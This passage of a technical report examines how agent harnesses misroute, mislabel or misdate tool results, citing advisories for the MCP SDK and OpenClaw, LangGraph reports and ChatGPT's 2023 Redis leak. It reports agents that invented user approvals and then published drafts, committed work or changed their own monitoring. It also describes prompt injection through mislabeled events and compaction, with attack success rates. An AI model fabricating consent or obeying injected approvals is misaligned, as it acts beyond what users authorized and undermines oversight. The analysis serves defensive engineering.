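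All three bug studies found roughly two or three atomicity violations for every order violation. This is suggestive, but the samples include only bugs that people reported and fixed, and at least one bug appears in both Node.js studies. None of the studies covers agent harnesses, where the proportions could be quite different.

Two of the order violations that Davis and colleagues found are what they call commutative ordering violations, a type they believe nobody had described before. A program starts several operations that can finish in any order and should wait for all of them, but it continues too early. An agent makes the same mistake if it starts two test suites and deploys when the first one passes.

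### Correlation identifiers

A tool call's ID is a correlation identifier, a value that the sender includes in a request and the receiver copies into the reply so that the sender can match the two. Designers of remote procedure calls, which let a program run a function on another computer almost as if it were local, worked out how such identifiers should behave. The best-known early account is Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984). According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, their call identifier combines the calling machine, the process and a sequence number, so it identifies the caller, which a tool call's ID usually doesn't.

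The sequence number also lets the receiver recognise duplicates. *Remote Procedure Call*, a technical report on one such system, sets out what the receiver should do with a call from a process that it has already heard from:

- If the number is older than the latest one, the receiver ignores the call.
- If the number matches the latest call and that call is still running, the receiver ignores the new copy.
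- If the number matches a call that the receiver has just answered, it sends the answer again, because the first copy probably got lost.
- If the number is new, the receiver runs the call.

These rules show why reusing an identifier is harmful. If a caller gave a new question the same number as its last one, the receiver would treat it as a duplicate and either ignore it or send back the old answer. Reuse can also mislead the caller, as when the Boston flight results arrived late and looked like the answer for Austin.

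A receiver normally needs a record of past calls to recognise duplicates. Liskov, Shrira and Wroclawski designed a protocol that works even when the receiver has no stored information about the sender. The protocol relies on clocks that roughly agree. If they drift apart, it slows down but still gives correct answers. A similar approach might help a harness that has lost its registry in a crash.

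When a remote procedure call gets no answer, the software resends it with the same number, so the receiver can identify both copies as one request. An agent's model may instead retry by writing a new tool call with a new ID. A payment tool could then charge a customer twice, even though every call ID was unique.

### Five kinds of failure

Researchers already apply the classical terms to agents, but not always with the same meaning. In *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents*, Li, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied 158 bugs in agents that take images and other non-text input. They use "data race" when the environment changes after the agent takes a snapshot of it, so that the planned action no longer fits. This is an atomicity violation by the 2008 definitions, since the snapshot and the action should form a unit. They use "atomicity violation" when the agent takes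 its next snapshot before the environment has settled, which could equally be an order violation.

Classifying failures by the missing label avoids this ambiguity. It also suggests what a developer would have to restore. The table gives five kinds.

| Failure | Label lost | Classical counterpart | Where the analogy is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong destination | Call ID, task ID or session ID | A reply with a missing or reused correlation identifier | Ordinary software can reject a reply that matches no request, but a model may find a use for it |
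| Wrong author or trust | Role or trust label | An information-flow fault | The fault doesn't need concurrency |
| Out of date | State version | A TOCTOU flaw or stale read | There may be no attacker, and an old result can still be useful evidence |
| Duplicated | Call ID, or an ID for the completion | A duplicate message | A model's retry has a new call ID |
| Out of order | The order of the calls and changes | An order violation | The intended order may exist only in the user's request |

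Of these failures, wrong authorship is the one that race research describes least well. Information-flow research, which studies where data comes from and where it may go, fits better. One common rule in that field is that data from an untrusted source must not enter a place reserved for a trusted one. A harness breaks this rule when it puts a test log into a message that appears to come from the user. If it did this with every result, it would break the rule every time, even if it ran one tool at a time and waited for each to finish.

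Timing can still expose the fault. If a harness returns fast results as tool output and turns only late ones into user messages, a developer who tests it with fast tools will never see the problem. Slowing the tools down could reveal it, but the developer would also have to check who appears to have written each message.

Being out of date is more a matter of degree for agents than the classical definition suggests. A's pass is good evidence that version 2 works if the edit between version 1 and version 2 only corrects a comment, but very weak evidence if the edit rewrites the payment code. A state version shows that something has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change matters.

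Duplicate messages are also harder to ignore in a transcript. A conventional program can discard the second copy before it has any effect, but if a harness writes "payment failed" into the transcript twice, the model may reasonably conclude that two payments failed and retry both.

Some failures seem to fit more than one row. If run B's failure arrives first and the agent matches it to run A, the unexpected order triggers the mistake. But a call ID would have prevented the mistake, so the failure belongs under "wrong destination". "Out of order" covers cases where each message is matched to the right call but the sequence is misleading. For example, a deployment tool might report that a release is live and then that it has rolled the release back. If the harness delivers the two reports in reverse, the agent will tell the user that the release is live.

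## How does a result reach the wrong task, session or client?

Routing software misdelivers a result when it looks up the destination and gets one that belongs to another task, session or client. The code usually works for a single user and fails only when requests overlap. In the cases below, the cause is a repeated identifier, an object shared by several callers, or an uncollected reply to a cancelled request.

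OpenAI and the maintainers of MCP's TypeScript software each confirmed a fault and described a fix. But the reports about LangGraph, a framework for building agents, come from users, and some may describe mistakes in the users' own code.

### Two requests with the same number

The MCP TypeScript SDK is the official kit for writing MCP clients and servers in TypeScript. In February 2026, its maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-25536, that could send one client's data to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity 7.1 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as a race condition.

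The full advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), describes two separate faults. One is in the transport, the object that receives a client's requests over the web and sends back the replies. The transport maps each request's ID to a stream, the open connection on which the client is waiting. The SDK's clients number their requests from 0, so two clients can easily send the same ID. This is harmless if each client has its own transport, but some servers used one transport for all their clients.

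Suppose Alice's agent and Bob's agent both use the same hosted test runner, and each happens to call it as request 2:

| Event | Where the map sends replies to request 2 |
|---|---|
| Alice's client sends request 2 | Alice's stream |
| Bob's client sends request 2 | Bob's stream, which overwrites Alice's |
| Alice's tests finish and pass | Bob's stream, so Bob's client receives Alice's result |

Bob's client is waiting for a reply to request 2, so it accepts Alice's result. Alice's client keeps waiting because the map no longer has an entry that points to her stream. If Bob's tests had finished first, he would have received his own result, and the only symptom would have been that Alice's never arrived.

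The origin labels don't help Bob's agent here. His harness has recorded which tool call made request 2, so it puts Alice's result into the transcript under that call's ID. The model sees an ordinary tool result in the right place with a valid call ID. If Bob had told his agent to deploy when the tests pass, the agent would have no reason not to deploy.

The severity score mainly reflects the leak of Alice's data, rating harm to confidentiality as high and harm to integrity as low. The integrity rating seems too low when the client is an agent that acts on whatever it receives.

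This fault could affect every type of request, including tool calls and file reads. It was most common in stateless servers, which keep no session between requests. In version 1.26.0, a stateless transport raises an error if it receives a second request, so developers must create a new transport for each request. This check has probably become more useful since July, when the new MCP specification removed sessions from the protocol.

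A similar collision can happen in storage. CNOE's *Per-Agent MongoDB Checkpoint Persistence* (2026), a design document from an open-source project, describes a supervisor agent with 15 helpers. The supervisor passes its conversation ID to the helpers, which use it as their own, so the ID doesn't distinguish the agents within a conversation. When all of them saved checkpoints (snapshots of an agent's state) in one database collection, checkpoints from different agents could have the same key. The supervisor could then load a checkpoint from the helper for Jira, a work-tracking program.

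Developers can fix this kind of fault by adding information to the identifier or by reducing the scope in which it must be unique. Birrell and Nelson's call identifiers for remote procedure calls include the calling machine and process, so Alice's request 2 and Bob's would have had different identifiers. The MCP maintainers and CNOE reduced the scope. CNOE gave each agent its own storage, where the conversation ID is enough.

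### One server for several clients

The other MCP fault can occur even when every client has its own transport. The SDK's server object has a single field for its current transport, and connecting a new client overwrites that field.

Suppose Alice starts a long job and then Bob connects. When Alice's job reports progress, the server sends the update through the transport in the field, which is now Bob's. Bob receives Alice's update if he has a request in progress with the same number as hers; otherwise, the transport raises an error.

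An MCP server can ask the user a question in the middle of a job, or ask the client's model to generate text. These requests follow the same path, so Bob could see a question about Alice's job and answer it. Notices that don't belong to any request always go to the client that connected last, even if no numbers match.

GitHub's advisory is inconsistent about final results. Its opening description says the server routes them correctly because it records the transport when it begins handling a request. A later passage says final results are affected in most cases. If Alice's request reaches the server through her old transport after Bob has connected, the server records Bob's transport instead, so her result doesn't reach her client, which times out.

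The later passage is more credible because it explains exactly how the fault occurs. If it is right, the advisory's checklist is too lenient. The checklist lists a shared server as safe in some stateless setups, as long as its tools only return results. The table shows which setups are exposed according to the checklist, without that exception.

| Setup | Shared-transport fault | Shared-server fault |
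|---|---|---|
| New server and transport for each request | No | No |
| Sessions, each with its own server | No | No |
| Sessions that share one server | No | Yes |
| Stateless, with new transports but one server | No | Yes |
| Stateless, with one transport and one server | Yes | Yes |

In version 1.26.0, a server raises an error if a developer tries to connect it to a second transport while the first is still connected. Jobs also check that their request is still active before sending a message, so they don't send anything after their connection has closed.

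These checks detect when an object is reused, but they don't compare the owner of a result with the client about to receive it. They would therefore miss a mix-up in the developer's own code, such as a session table that returns Bob's server for Alice's session ID.

### Shared lists and labels in LangGraph

In LangGraph, a developer describes an agent as a graph of steps and compiles it into a runnable object. The object's `astream` function delivers a model's output piece by piece as the model generates it. Web applications often compile the graph once and use it for every request. In the forum post *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, kzoltan reports that this can send one caller's text to another.

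Pawel Twardziak, another user, traced a possible cause through the source code. LangGraph attaches a handler to each run, which copies the model's output into that caller's stream. A callback manager holds the list of handlers. If Alice's and Bob's runs use the same manager, the leak happens like this:

1. LangGraph starts Alice's run. It gives the run the manager's own list instead of a copy, and adds Alice's handler to the list.
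2. LangGraph starts Bob's run with the same list and adds Bob's handler.
3. Bob's model generates some text. Both handlers are on the list, so both receive it.
4. Bob's text appears in his own stream and in Alice's.

Bob gets a complete and correct answer, so he has no way to notice the leak. Only Alice sees something strange.

According to Twardziak, two runs can share a callback manager if a developer passes them the same settings object with a manager already in it. He says this can also happen on Python versions older than 3.11, where LangGraph can't reliably keep the context of concurrent tasks separate. He recommends creating new settings for each call and, on those older versions, passing them explicitly to the model.

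The code he quotes is good evidence that LangGraph shares the list, but weaker evidence that the list caused the original problem. kzoltan's test script gives each run its own settings without a callback manager, so it doesn't meet the first condition. The script also uses a fake model that takes its two prepared answers from a single shared queue. If Bob's run reaches the queue first, it takes the answer meant for Alice, which looks like a leak between streams even if every handler works properly.

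kzoltan then posted a second script that tests for a different fault and uses a real model to avoid the problem with the queue. LangGraph labels each piece of output with a thread ID. A "thread" in LangGraph is a saved conversation, unlike the threads that run a program's instructions. According to the script's notes, LangGraph can write the first caller's thread ID into settings that belong to the shared graph, and later callers' output then carries that ID. In this version, Bob receives his own text with Alice's label on it. An application that uses the label to decide where to save or display the text would then put it in Alice's conversation.

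The notes say this happens only if the graph's settings already contain a section for labels, which they do when a developer gives the agent a name. The workaround they give is to reset the graph's settings before every run. But kzoltan posted no output from the script and was unsure whether the behavior was a bug or just a "trap". Nobody in the thread replied to the second script, and no reply in the thread is marked as coming from a LangGraph maintainer.

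An earlier assurance contradicts the second script. A reply in *Is a LangGraph compiled graph thread-safe / advised for concurrent use?* calls sharing a graph "entirely safe" and adds that running a graph never changes it. In zhaidarbek's *Is compiled graph thread-safe in Langgraph?*, a message from October 2024 attributes that assurance to the team at LangChain, the company behind LangGraph. The script uses a Claude model dated October 2025, so the code may have changed in between, and each source could be right about some versions and wrong about others. The obvious check would be to run the script on the current version.

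A related report, issue 2040 from March 2026, concerns LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version. It is titled *Cross-thread checkpoint data contamination when using singleton agent with concurrent invocations*. A singleton is one object that the whole program shares. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of misbound tool results, describes the issue as a report from a production system in which state from one conversation contaminated another and affected later tool calls.

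This could be more serious than a leak between streams. An agent reloads its checkpoint when it resumes a conversation, so another user's data could influence it long after the two requests overlapped. But Zhi and colleagues don't give a cause, a fix or a response from the maintainers, so issue 2040 is best treated as an unconfirmed report.

Still, shared-state faults do occur in agent code. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on bug reports collected from 13 frameworks and lists corrupted shared state as one of its six categories. That category includes cases where two steps share a mutable object by accident. In the paper's LangGraph example, parallel workers write their results to the same shared field, and one result silently overwrites the other.

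In *Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants*, arun477, a user of another framework, Agno, reports that agents with different session IDs ended up with duplicate session state, although their message histories stayed separate. The problem occurred when the agents ran as threads in one process, which share memory, and disappeared when they ran in separate processes. This suggests the cause was a shared object in memory, since a fault in the session IDs themselves would probably have affected both setups.

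Agno's developers didn't confirm a cause in that discussion. In January 2026, they changed the framework to run each request on a new copy of the agent. Agno's announcement, *Per-request isolation delivers safer concurrency and simpler multi-tenant operations* (2026), says this eliminates leaks of state between requests but doesn't mention the user's report.

Creating a new object for each run keeps the runs separate only if the objects don't share mutable state. In the LangGraph case, each run had its own manager object, but the objects pointed to the same list. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft tells developers to create new components for each workflow and make sure those components don't share mutable state.

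### A reply left on the connection

The best-documented case of misrouting predates most of these frameworks. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to Redis, a fast data store. OpenAI cached user information in Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request.

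The library kept a pool of open connections and reused them for different requests. On each connection, replies came back in the same order as the requests, and the library matched them by that order alone. One cancellation was enough to break the match:

1. The server sends a request for Alice's data.
2. The server cancels the request before it reads the reply.
3. Redis sends the reply anyway, and it stays unread on the connection.
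4. The library returns the connection to the pool.
5. The server uses the same connection to request Bob's data, reads the first reply it finds, and gets Alice's.

The fault can also continue past the next request. An engineer's blog, selfboot.cn (2023), reproduced it by storing two values, `foo` and `bar`, and cancelling a request for `foo`. The next request asked for `bar` and received `foo`, and every later command on the connection also received the reply to the one before it.

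In most cases, according to OpenAI, the mismatch caused a server error and the user had to try again. But if the old reply happened to be the type of data the new request expected, the server accepted it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made these mismatches more common.

The bug may have exposed payment-related information belonging to 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The information included names, email addresses, payment addresses, card expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but never full card numbers. Another subscriber could see this information only by opening the subscription page or a confirmation email during that window. OpenAI believes the number of people whose data someone else saw was extremely low.

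A developer reported the bug in the library on March 17, three days before the outage, and fixing it took several attempts. According to selfboot.cn, version 4.5.3 tried to protect requests from cancellation until the library had read the reply, but the fix didn't cover ordinary commands. Its test also missed the bug because it waited a full second before cancelling, and the reply had already arrived by then. To make the test more reliable, a developer added a 0.1-second delay in each direction between the client and Redis, which left enough time to cancel before the reply arrived.

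Version 4.5.4 protected all commands and stopped the mix-ups, but programs could no longer actually cancel a request, and some could hang forever. Version 4.5.5 used a simpler fix, closing the connection whenever something interrupted a read. This discards the unread reply, and the next request opens a new connection. The library had already closed connections after ordinary errors, but Python doesn't treat a cancellation as one, so connections had stayed open after cancelled requests.

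OpenAI also added a check that the data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. This check is broader than the MCP guards because it works regardless of how the data reached the wrong user. It would catch errors caused by a repeated identifier or a shared object as well as an abandoned reply, provided that the data identifies its owner. A harness couldn't use this check on an MCP tool result that contains only "all tests passed", because the result doesn't identify its owner.

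The same fault could affect agents. Agno creates a new copy of the agent for each request but still shares database connections, so its users depend on the connection library to handle cancellations correctly. Agents also lack some of the accidental protection that ChatGPT had in 2023, when most mismatched replies caused an error because they were the wrong type of data. Most tool results are text, and a model can read any text, so a mismatched result may not cause an error.

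The same bug could also occur without a database, in a harness that keeps one shell open for a series of commands. If the harness stops waiting for a slow test run but leaves the shell open, the tests' output may arrive while it is reading the output of the next command. The harness would then record "all tests passed" under the wrong call ID. Closing the shell after a cancellation would prevent this, just as closing the connection did for Redis, but the agent would lose its working directory and any other settings that existed only in that shell.

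## How does tool output come to look like a message from the user or the system?

A harness can deliver a tool result to the right conversation but label it with the wrong author, as happened when the harness wrote run B's log into the transcript as a user message. Harnesses make this mistake both when they write a message into the transcript and when they summarize the transcript later. A model can also misread the author of a correctly labeled message, and someone watching the screen can't easily tell whether the harness or the model made the error.

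### Background output in system events

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. When something happens outside the conversation, such as a background command finishing, OpenClaw adds an event to the model's prompt. A trusted event has the label "System:" and the authority that goes with it, so OpenClaw should mark events that contain outside text as untrusted. Its 2026 security advisories cover several cases in which it failed to do this, and one in which it accepted events it should have rejected.

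OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes the case closest to the two test runs, in which output from background jobs could enter OpenClaw's prompt as a trusted system event. OpenClaw had a step that lowered the trust of events about executed commands, but it didn't cover local commands that finished asynchronously. If run B had finished this way, the model would have received the old comment in its log, "known failure, go ahead and deploy", as part of a trusted system event.

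According to the advisory, this allowed prompt injection (hiding instructions in text an agent reads) in later turns. OSV rates the fault 7.3 out of 10, or high. It affected versions up to 2026.4.2, and the developers fixed it in 2026.4.8. The stated scope is a local assistant that its user controls, so the rating doesn't cover companies that run OpenClaw as a shared service for many customers.

Scheduled jobs had a similar fault. OpenClaw can start a separate agent when it receives a webhook, a message that another service sends over the web when something happens. According to GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026), OpenClaw could add that agent's output to the main session's queue without the flag `trusted: false`, and then displayed the output as a trusted system event. OpenClaw therefore treated output as trusted unless it was flagged otherwise. If it had treated unflagged output as untrusted,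 the same oversight would only have made the model too cautious.

Security databases disagree on how serious this fault was. GitLab calls the severity low in its text but scores it 5.3, which is medium. OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) scores it 6.3. GitLab rated the fault as doing a little harm to integrity and none to confidentiality, while OSV did the reverse. The disagreement is understandable, because a wrong trust label does no damage until a model acts on it. GitLab also says the fault can strengthen a prompt injection but doesn't directly bypass authentication, the rules on which tools the agent may use, or the sandbox.

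Programs can also send OpenClaw a message to wake the agent. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) reports that OpenClaw put the contents of these messages in the trusted system channel if the sender had authenticated. But authentication only identifies the sender, and a calendar service with a valid password might pass on an invitation that a stranger wrote. In a fourth case, GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026), events from hooks (code that runs when something specific happens) could queue unsanitized outside input as trusted system events.

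In the last case, the result is forged. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, can ask a paired node, such as another computer, to run a command. OffSeq's *GHSA-3c6j-hq33-3jv4* explains that the gateway accepted a node's reports about executed commands without checking that they matched a request it had authorized. An attacker who controlled a paired node could therefore invent a result for a command that nobody had requested. The gateway could have rejected such a report by checking for a correlation identifier.

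| Text that gained too much trust | Severity | Fixed in | Part played by asynchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background command output | 7.3, high | 2026.4.8 | Asynchronous completions missed the downgrade |
| Wake messages | 7.8, high | 2026.4.8 | They arrive at any time, but aren't tool results |
| Hook events | 7.5, high | 2026.4.10 | None stated |
| Scheduled-job output | 5.3 or 6.3, medium | 2026.4.20 | A separate run's output joins the main session later |
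| Reports of executed commands | High | 2026.5.18 | Reports arrive apart from requests, so the gateway has to match them |

OpenClaw's developers needed three releases to close the first four paths, all of which led to the same trusted label. This suggests that the code for each path set the label separately, so the developers could set it incorrectly each time they added a new source of events.

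### Deliveries that counted as keyboard input

In Claude Code, the mislabeled text gained the user's authority instead of the system's. Anthropic's June 2026 release notes for version 2.1.183 describe a fault where Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input. In auto mode, such a message could approve an action waiting for permission. Claude Code now classifies these messages as task notifications, which can't approve anything.

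Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether the agent may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool output so instructions hidden in it can't reach the classifier, and removes the agent's prose so the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

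This design depends on accurate author labels. If a webhook's message is labeled as typed text, a filter that removes tool output will probably let it through, and the classifier will treat it as the user's own words. Anthropic's notes don't explain how the deliveries approved actions, so this is only a likely explanation. It would have exploited the classifier's main weakness, which is judging whether the user consented. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognized the danger but accepted something that looked like consent.

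Delegation changes the author label even when the harness works as intended. When the main agent gives a helper a task, the helper receives it as a user message, so the task looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at delegation, when it can still detect that the agent chose the task. This relabeling happens whether or not the main agent waits for the helper.

In version 2.1.205, released in July, Anthropic changed background task notifications to state that no human input has occurred, so that the agent doesn't act on approvals fabricated in the transcript. This fix is weaker than the June one because the model has to read and follow the added sentence, whereas the June change works in code regardless of what the model does.

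The wording of notifications matters more now that Claude Code delivers more results through them. Since November 6, Claude Code has moved tool calls to the background when an MCP server runs them as tasks, and it tells the model the result when they finish, according to Anthropic's changelog. Three days later, Anthropic fixed another problem, in the cloud sessions of Cowork, a related product. Before the fix, a hook that ran after a tool call could replace the user's answer to a question, and the model would have read the hook's text as that answer. The model now reads the user's original answer.

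### Approvals that the user never gave

Users had been reporting fabricated approvals for months. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes two incidents from January. In the first, he asked the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five typos, produced a message saying they were all intentional and asking for the article to go live, and then published the draft. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent insisted the message was his. In the second, the agent asked whether to repeat a flight search, then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying the results were good enough and he would check the missing routes himself.

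Dwyer's April follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects similar reports. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to tear down a server with an expensive AI processor and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress and treated its own reply as permission. Dwyer argues that this differs from ordinary hallucination and that the fault seems to be in the harness. He thinks the harness somehow labels the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why the model so confidently attributes them to the user.

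He then added an update expressing some doubts. Readers had seen similar behavior in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website, and it seemed to happen more often as a conversation approached the model's context limit.

*Edward James Young's Shortform* reports the same behavior in Claude Code sessions that were monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, the agent would write itself a message labeled as human, then act on it. In some of these messages, it requested a change to how it monitored the runs, and it then made the change.

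A comment on Young's post describes the case most clearly linked to asynchronous results. The agent had asked whether it should commit its work. Before the user replied, a notification arrived that a background agent had finished an experiment. The next message contained approval for the commit and a request to change the project's instructions, and the agent began reading a file before the user interrupted it. When the user objected, the agent agreed that the message wasn't from the user.

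The placeholder-and-notification pattern could plausibly cause this. The model asks a question, and the next message it receives has the user role but doesn't answer it, so the model fills in the missing answer. That would explain why Anthropic's July fix was a sentence in the notification. But one transcript isn't enough to show that the notification caused the approval, and Dwyer doesn't mention a background job finishing in either of his January incidents, though he suspected that Claude Code had started using more helper agents and using them badly.

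### Harness fault or role confusion?

The main alternative to Dwyer's explanation is that the harness labels the text correctly and the model ignores the label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call this role confusion. A model receives the whole transcript as one stream of text, in which special tags mark where each role begins and ends. They found that models infer the author largely from how the text sounds, even when the tags disagree. Their main experiment works like this:

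1. They take ordinary web text and put the same passages inside the tags for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.
2. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the tags around each piece of text. The passages are identical, so the probe can learn only the effect of the tags.
3. They apply the probe to real conversations in which they have replaced the correct tags with the wrong ones.

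When a user's message was placed inside tool tags, the probe still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20% of being tool output. This suggests that the models don't rely on the tags. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues hid a command in web pages and varied the text around it in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file. The agent complied in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as user text, and in 70% of those where it registered most.

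This second result is a correlation, and something else about the surrounding text could raise both numbers. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that the relationship holds among attempts that claimed the same author. They also changed the style of some attack text while keeping its argument. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the text was in the style of the model's own reasoning, and 10% of the time when it was not. This is better evidence that style matters, although it concerns text that imitates the model rather than the user.

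*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had already questioned whether training meant to teach models to separate roles does so, or only teaches them to recognize familiar attacks.

In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues apply their theory to the reports about Claude. They argue that Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as one. But they ran their probes on four open models, not on Claude, because the probes need access to a model's internal activity.

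Role confusion also fails to explain part of what Dwyer saw. It accounts for a model crediting its own words to the user, but not for the model writing a user's reply in the first place. A commenter on Young's post suggests that this happens because language models learn to predict all kinds of text, including the user's side of a conversation, and that the tags normally keep a model to its own side. A fabricated approval would then require the model to fail twice, first by writing the user's reply and then by reading it as something the user wrote.

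The wording of the messages counts against Dwyer's explanation. If the harness had mislabeled the model's reasoning, the text should read like reasoning, but a polite request to deploy, or thanks for solving a captcha, reads like a user's reply. The transcript in the comment on Young's post is also evidence against the explanation. The terminal marked the false approval with the symbol it uses for the agent's messages and the user's real reply with a different one, so the harness seems to have recorded the right author, though the display doesn't prove what the harness sent to the model.

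The best evidence would be the exact request that the harness sent just before the model acted on the approval. If the approval is in a user message that the user didn't type, the harness is at fault. If it's in an assistant message, the harness labeled it correctly and the model mistook who wrote it. A developer could then send the same request directly to the model many times to see how often the error recurs. To test the role of background jobs, the developer could repeat this with and without the completion notice.

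The evidence in Dwyer's update is weaker. Other products could have the same harness fault, so reports from them don't rule out the harness as the cause. Errors near the context limit could mean that the model handles long transcripts badly, but that is also when a harness is most likely to compact the transcript.

Both explanations can be true of one product. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), RYSH233, a user of the coding tool Cursor, reports that the agent received a choice of "B" that the user had never made, along with repeated requests to continue. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The client sometimes treated a complete reply as interrupted and added a message asking the model to continue. The model also sometimes repeated the tags that Cursor puts around user messages, and because Cursor didn't escape those tags, its output looked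 like a real message from the user. Together, the bugs created a loop that consumed part of the user's quota.

Cursor's staff later said the false requests to continue should be much less common in newer versions, but they were still tracking the invented user messages. A model mistake seems a more likely cause of Dwyer's incidents than a mislabeled message, though a harness that delivers completions in the user role probably makes such mistakes more likely.

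### Authorship lost in compaction

Compaction can remove an author label that was correct when the message arrived. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this in nine coding agents. Before summarizing the transcript, five of them join all the messages into one text and write the author's role in front of each. They don't escape text inside a tool result that looks like one of these role labels, so a web page can contain a line that appears to come from the user. The summarizer may then copy that line into the list of things the user wants. The harness discards the original messages, and with them the only record that the line came from a web page.

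The other four agents keep the messages typed, with the role in a separate field that web page content can't change. Dabirsiaghi tested all nine agents by putting the same false approval in a tool result and running each agent's real compaction prompt, along with its real flattening code if it had any, five times on each of three models.

| Agent | How it passes the transcript to the summarizer | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
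|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened text | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | Flattened text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Flattened text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed messages | 0 of 15 each |

A language model judged the summaries, and a model from a different family agreed with it on all 18 that it checked. In another test, using pi's prompt, 87% of summaries attributed the approval to the user when it had a false role label, but only 6% did when the same words had no label. This supports Dabirsiaghi's view that the flattening code is responsible. It also fits role confusion, since the summarizer can only use the text's appearance to tell who wrote it.

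The fault is in how the harness prepares the summary, so even a synchronous agent, which waits for every tool, would have it. But the result does become separated from its author over time, as a stale test result becomes separated from the version of the code it tested.

In most of the study, the prompts and models were real, but Dabirsiaghi wrote the conversations and called the summarizer directly instead of waiting for a session to fill up. To test whether a false approval led to action, he gave the summary to a simple agent that could run commands with no permission prompts or sandbox. The false attribution survived at every length he tried with pi, up to about 908,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the agent acted on it less often after long conversations. It ran the attacker's command in all five runs at about 26,000 tokens and in two of five at about 263,000. A real approval from the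 user gave the same numbers, so the agent acted less often because it was more careful about the command, not because it noticed the forgery.

Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole sequence in the real pi program. A scripted user asked for help with a failing test, and the agent fetched a setup guide from a web page. The guide had two versions, identical except that one included the false approval. The agent normally inspected the setup script and declined to run it. The operator then triggered compaction by hand, and the scripted user asked what came next. After compaction, the agent ran the script in three of six sessions with the false approval and in none of five without it.

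This supports the mechanism, but the 50% figure is shaky. All the sessions used one model, and Dabirsiaghi changed a setting so that pi would compact a short conversation. In one session without the false approval, the agent ran the script before any compaction. The result also depended on the user's next message. The agent never ran the script in the three sessions where the user replied only "ok", but after a slightly urgent message it ran the script in some sessions with each version of the guide. The 50% figure comes from the wording that separated the two versions most clearly. The paper is also inconsistent about the three successes. It reports that all three summaries credited the approval to the user, but later that one contained no explicit attribution.

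The agent's earlier refusal seems to be an important protection when it survives compaction. In another experiment, the agent carefully inspected the script and refused to run it in every transcript, and it later ran the script in only one of 50 runs. Summarizers often noticed when a false claim about the script contradicted the real tool results. They couldn't check claims about user approval in the same way, because a user can approve something without leaving any other evidence.

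The harness does have that evidence, since it still holds the user's real messages when the summary comes back. Dabirsiaghi's proposed check compares each claim that the summary attributes to the user with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the claim is closer to the untrusted text, the harness keeps it but labels it as unattributed. At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of the misattributed approvals and wrongly relabeled 2% of 324 legitimate claims. A stricter setting caught 82% but wrongly relabeled 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words relabeled at least 72% of the legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase.

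Adding a rule to the prompt worked less well. Gemini CLI's rule against following instructions found in the transcript stopped about 13% of misattributions on Claude and 25% on GPT models when Dabirsiaghi tried it with flattened text. A summarizer can follow that rule and still record the false approval as something the user said. The code check also has weaknesses, since the legitimate claims came from only four sessions and nobody has tested it against an attacker who imitates the user's wording. Escaping the role labels before flattening is simpler and should lower the misattribution rate to about that of unlabeled text.

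Typed messages and the code check might not help if the harness had already delivered a late result as plain text in the user role, a case that Dabirsiaghi didn't test. The typed role would still wrongly identify the user as the author. If the harness counted the result as a real user message, the check would compare the summary with the test log and wrongly confirm that the user had said it.

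## What goes wrong when a result is out of date by the time it is used?

A tool result can reach the right conversation with the right call ID and author and still mislead the agent if what it describes has changed since the tool ran. Run A's pass on version 1 is an example. Researchers usually treat this as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Most of their experiments use agents that wait for each tool, so the gap between the check and the use lasts only seconds. Background jobs and restored checkpoints can make the gap far longer.

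### Checks and uses in ordinary tasks

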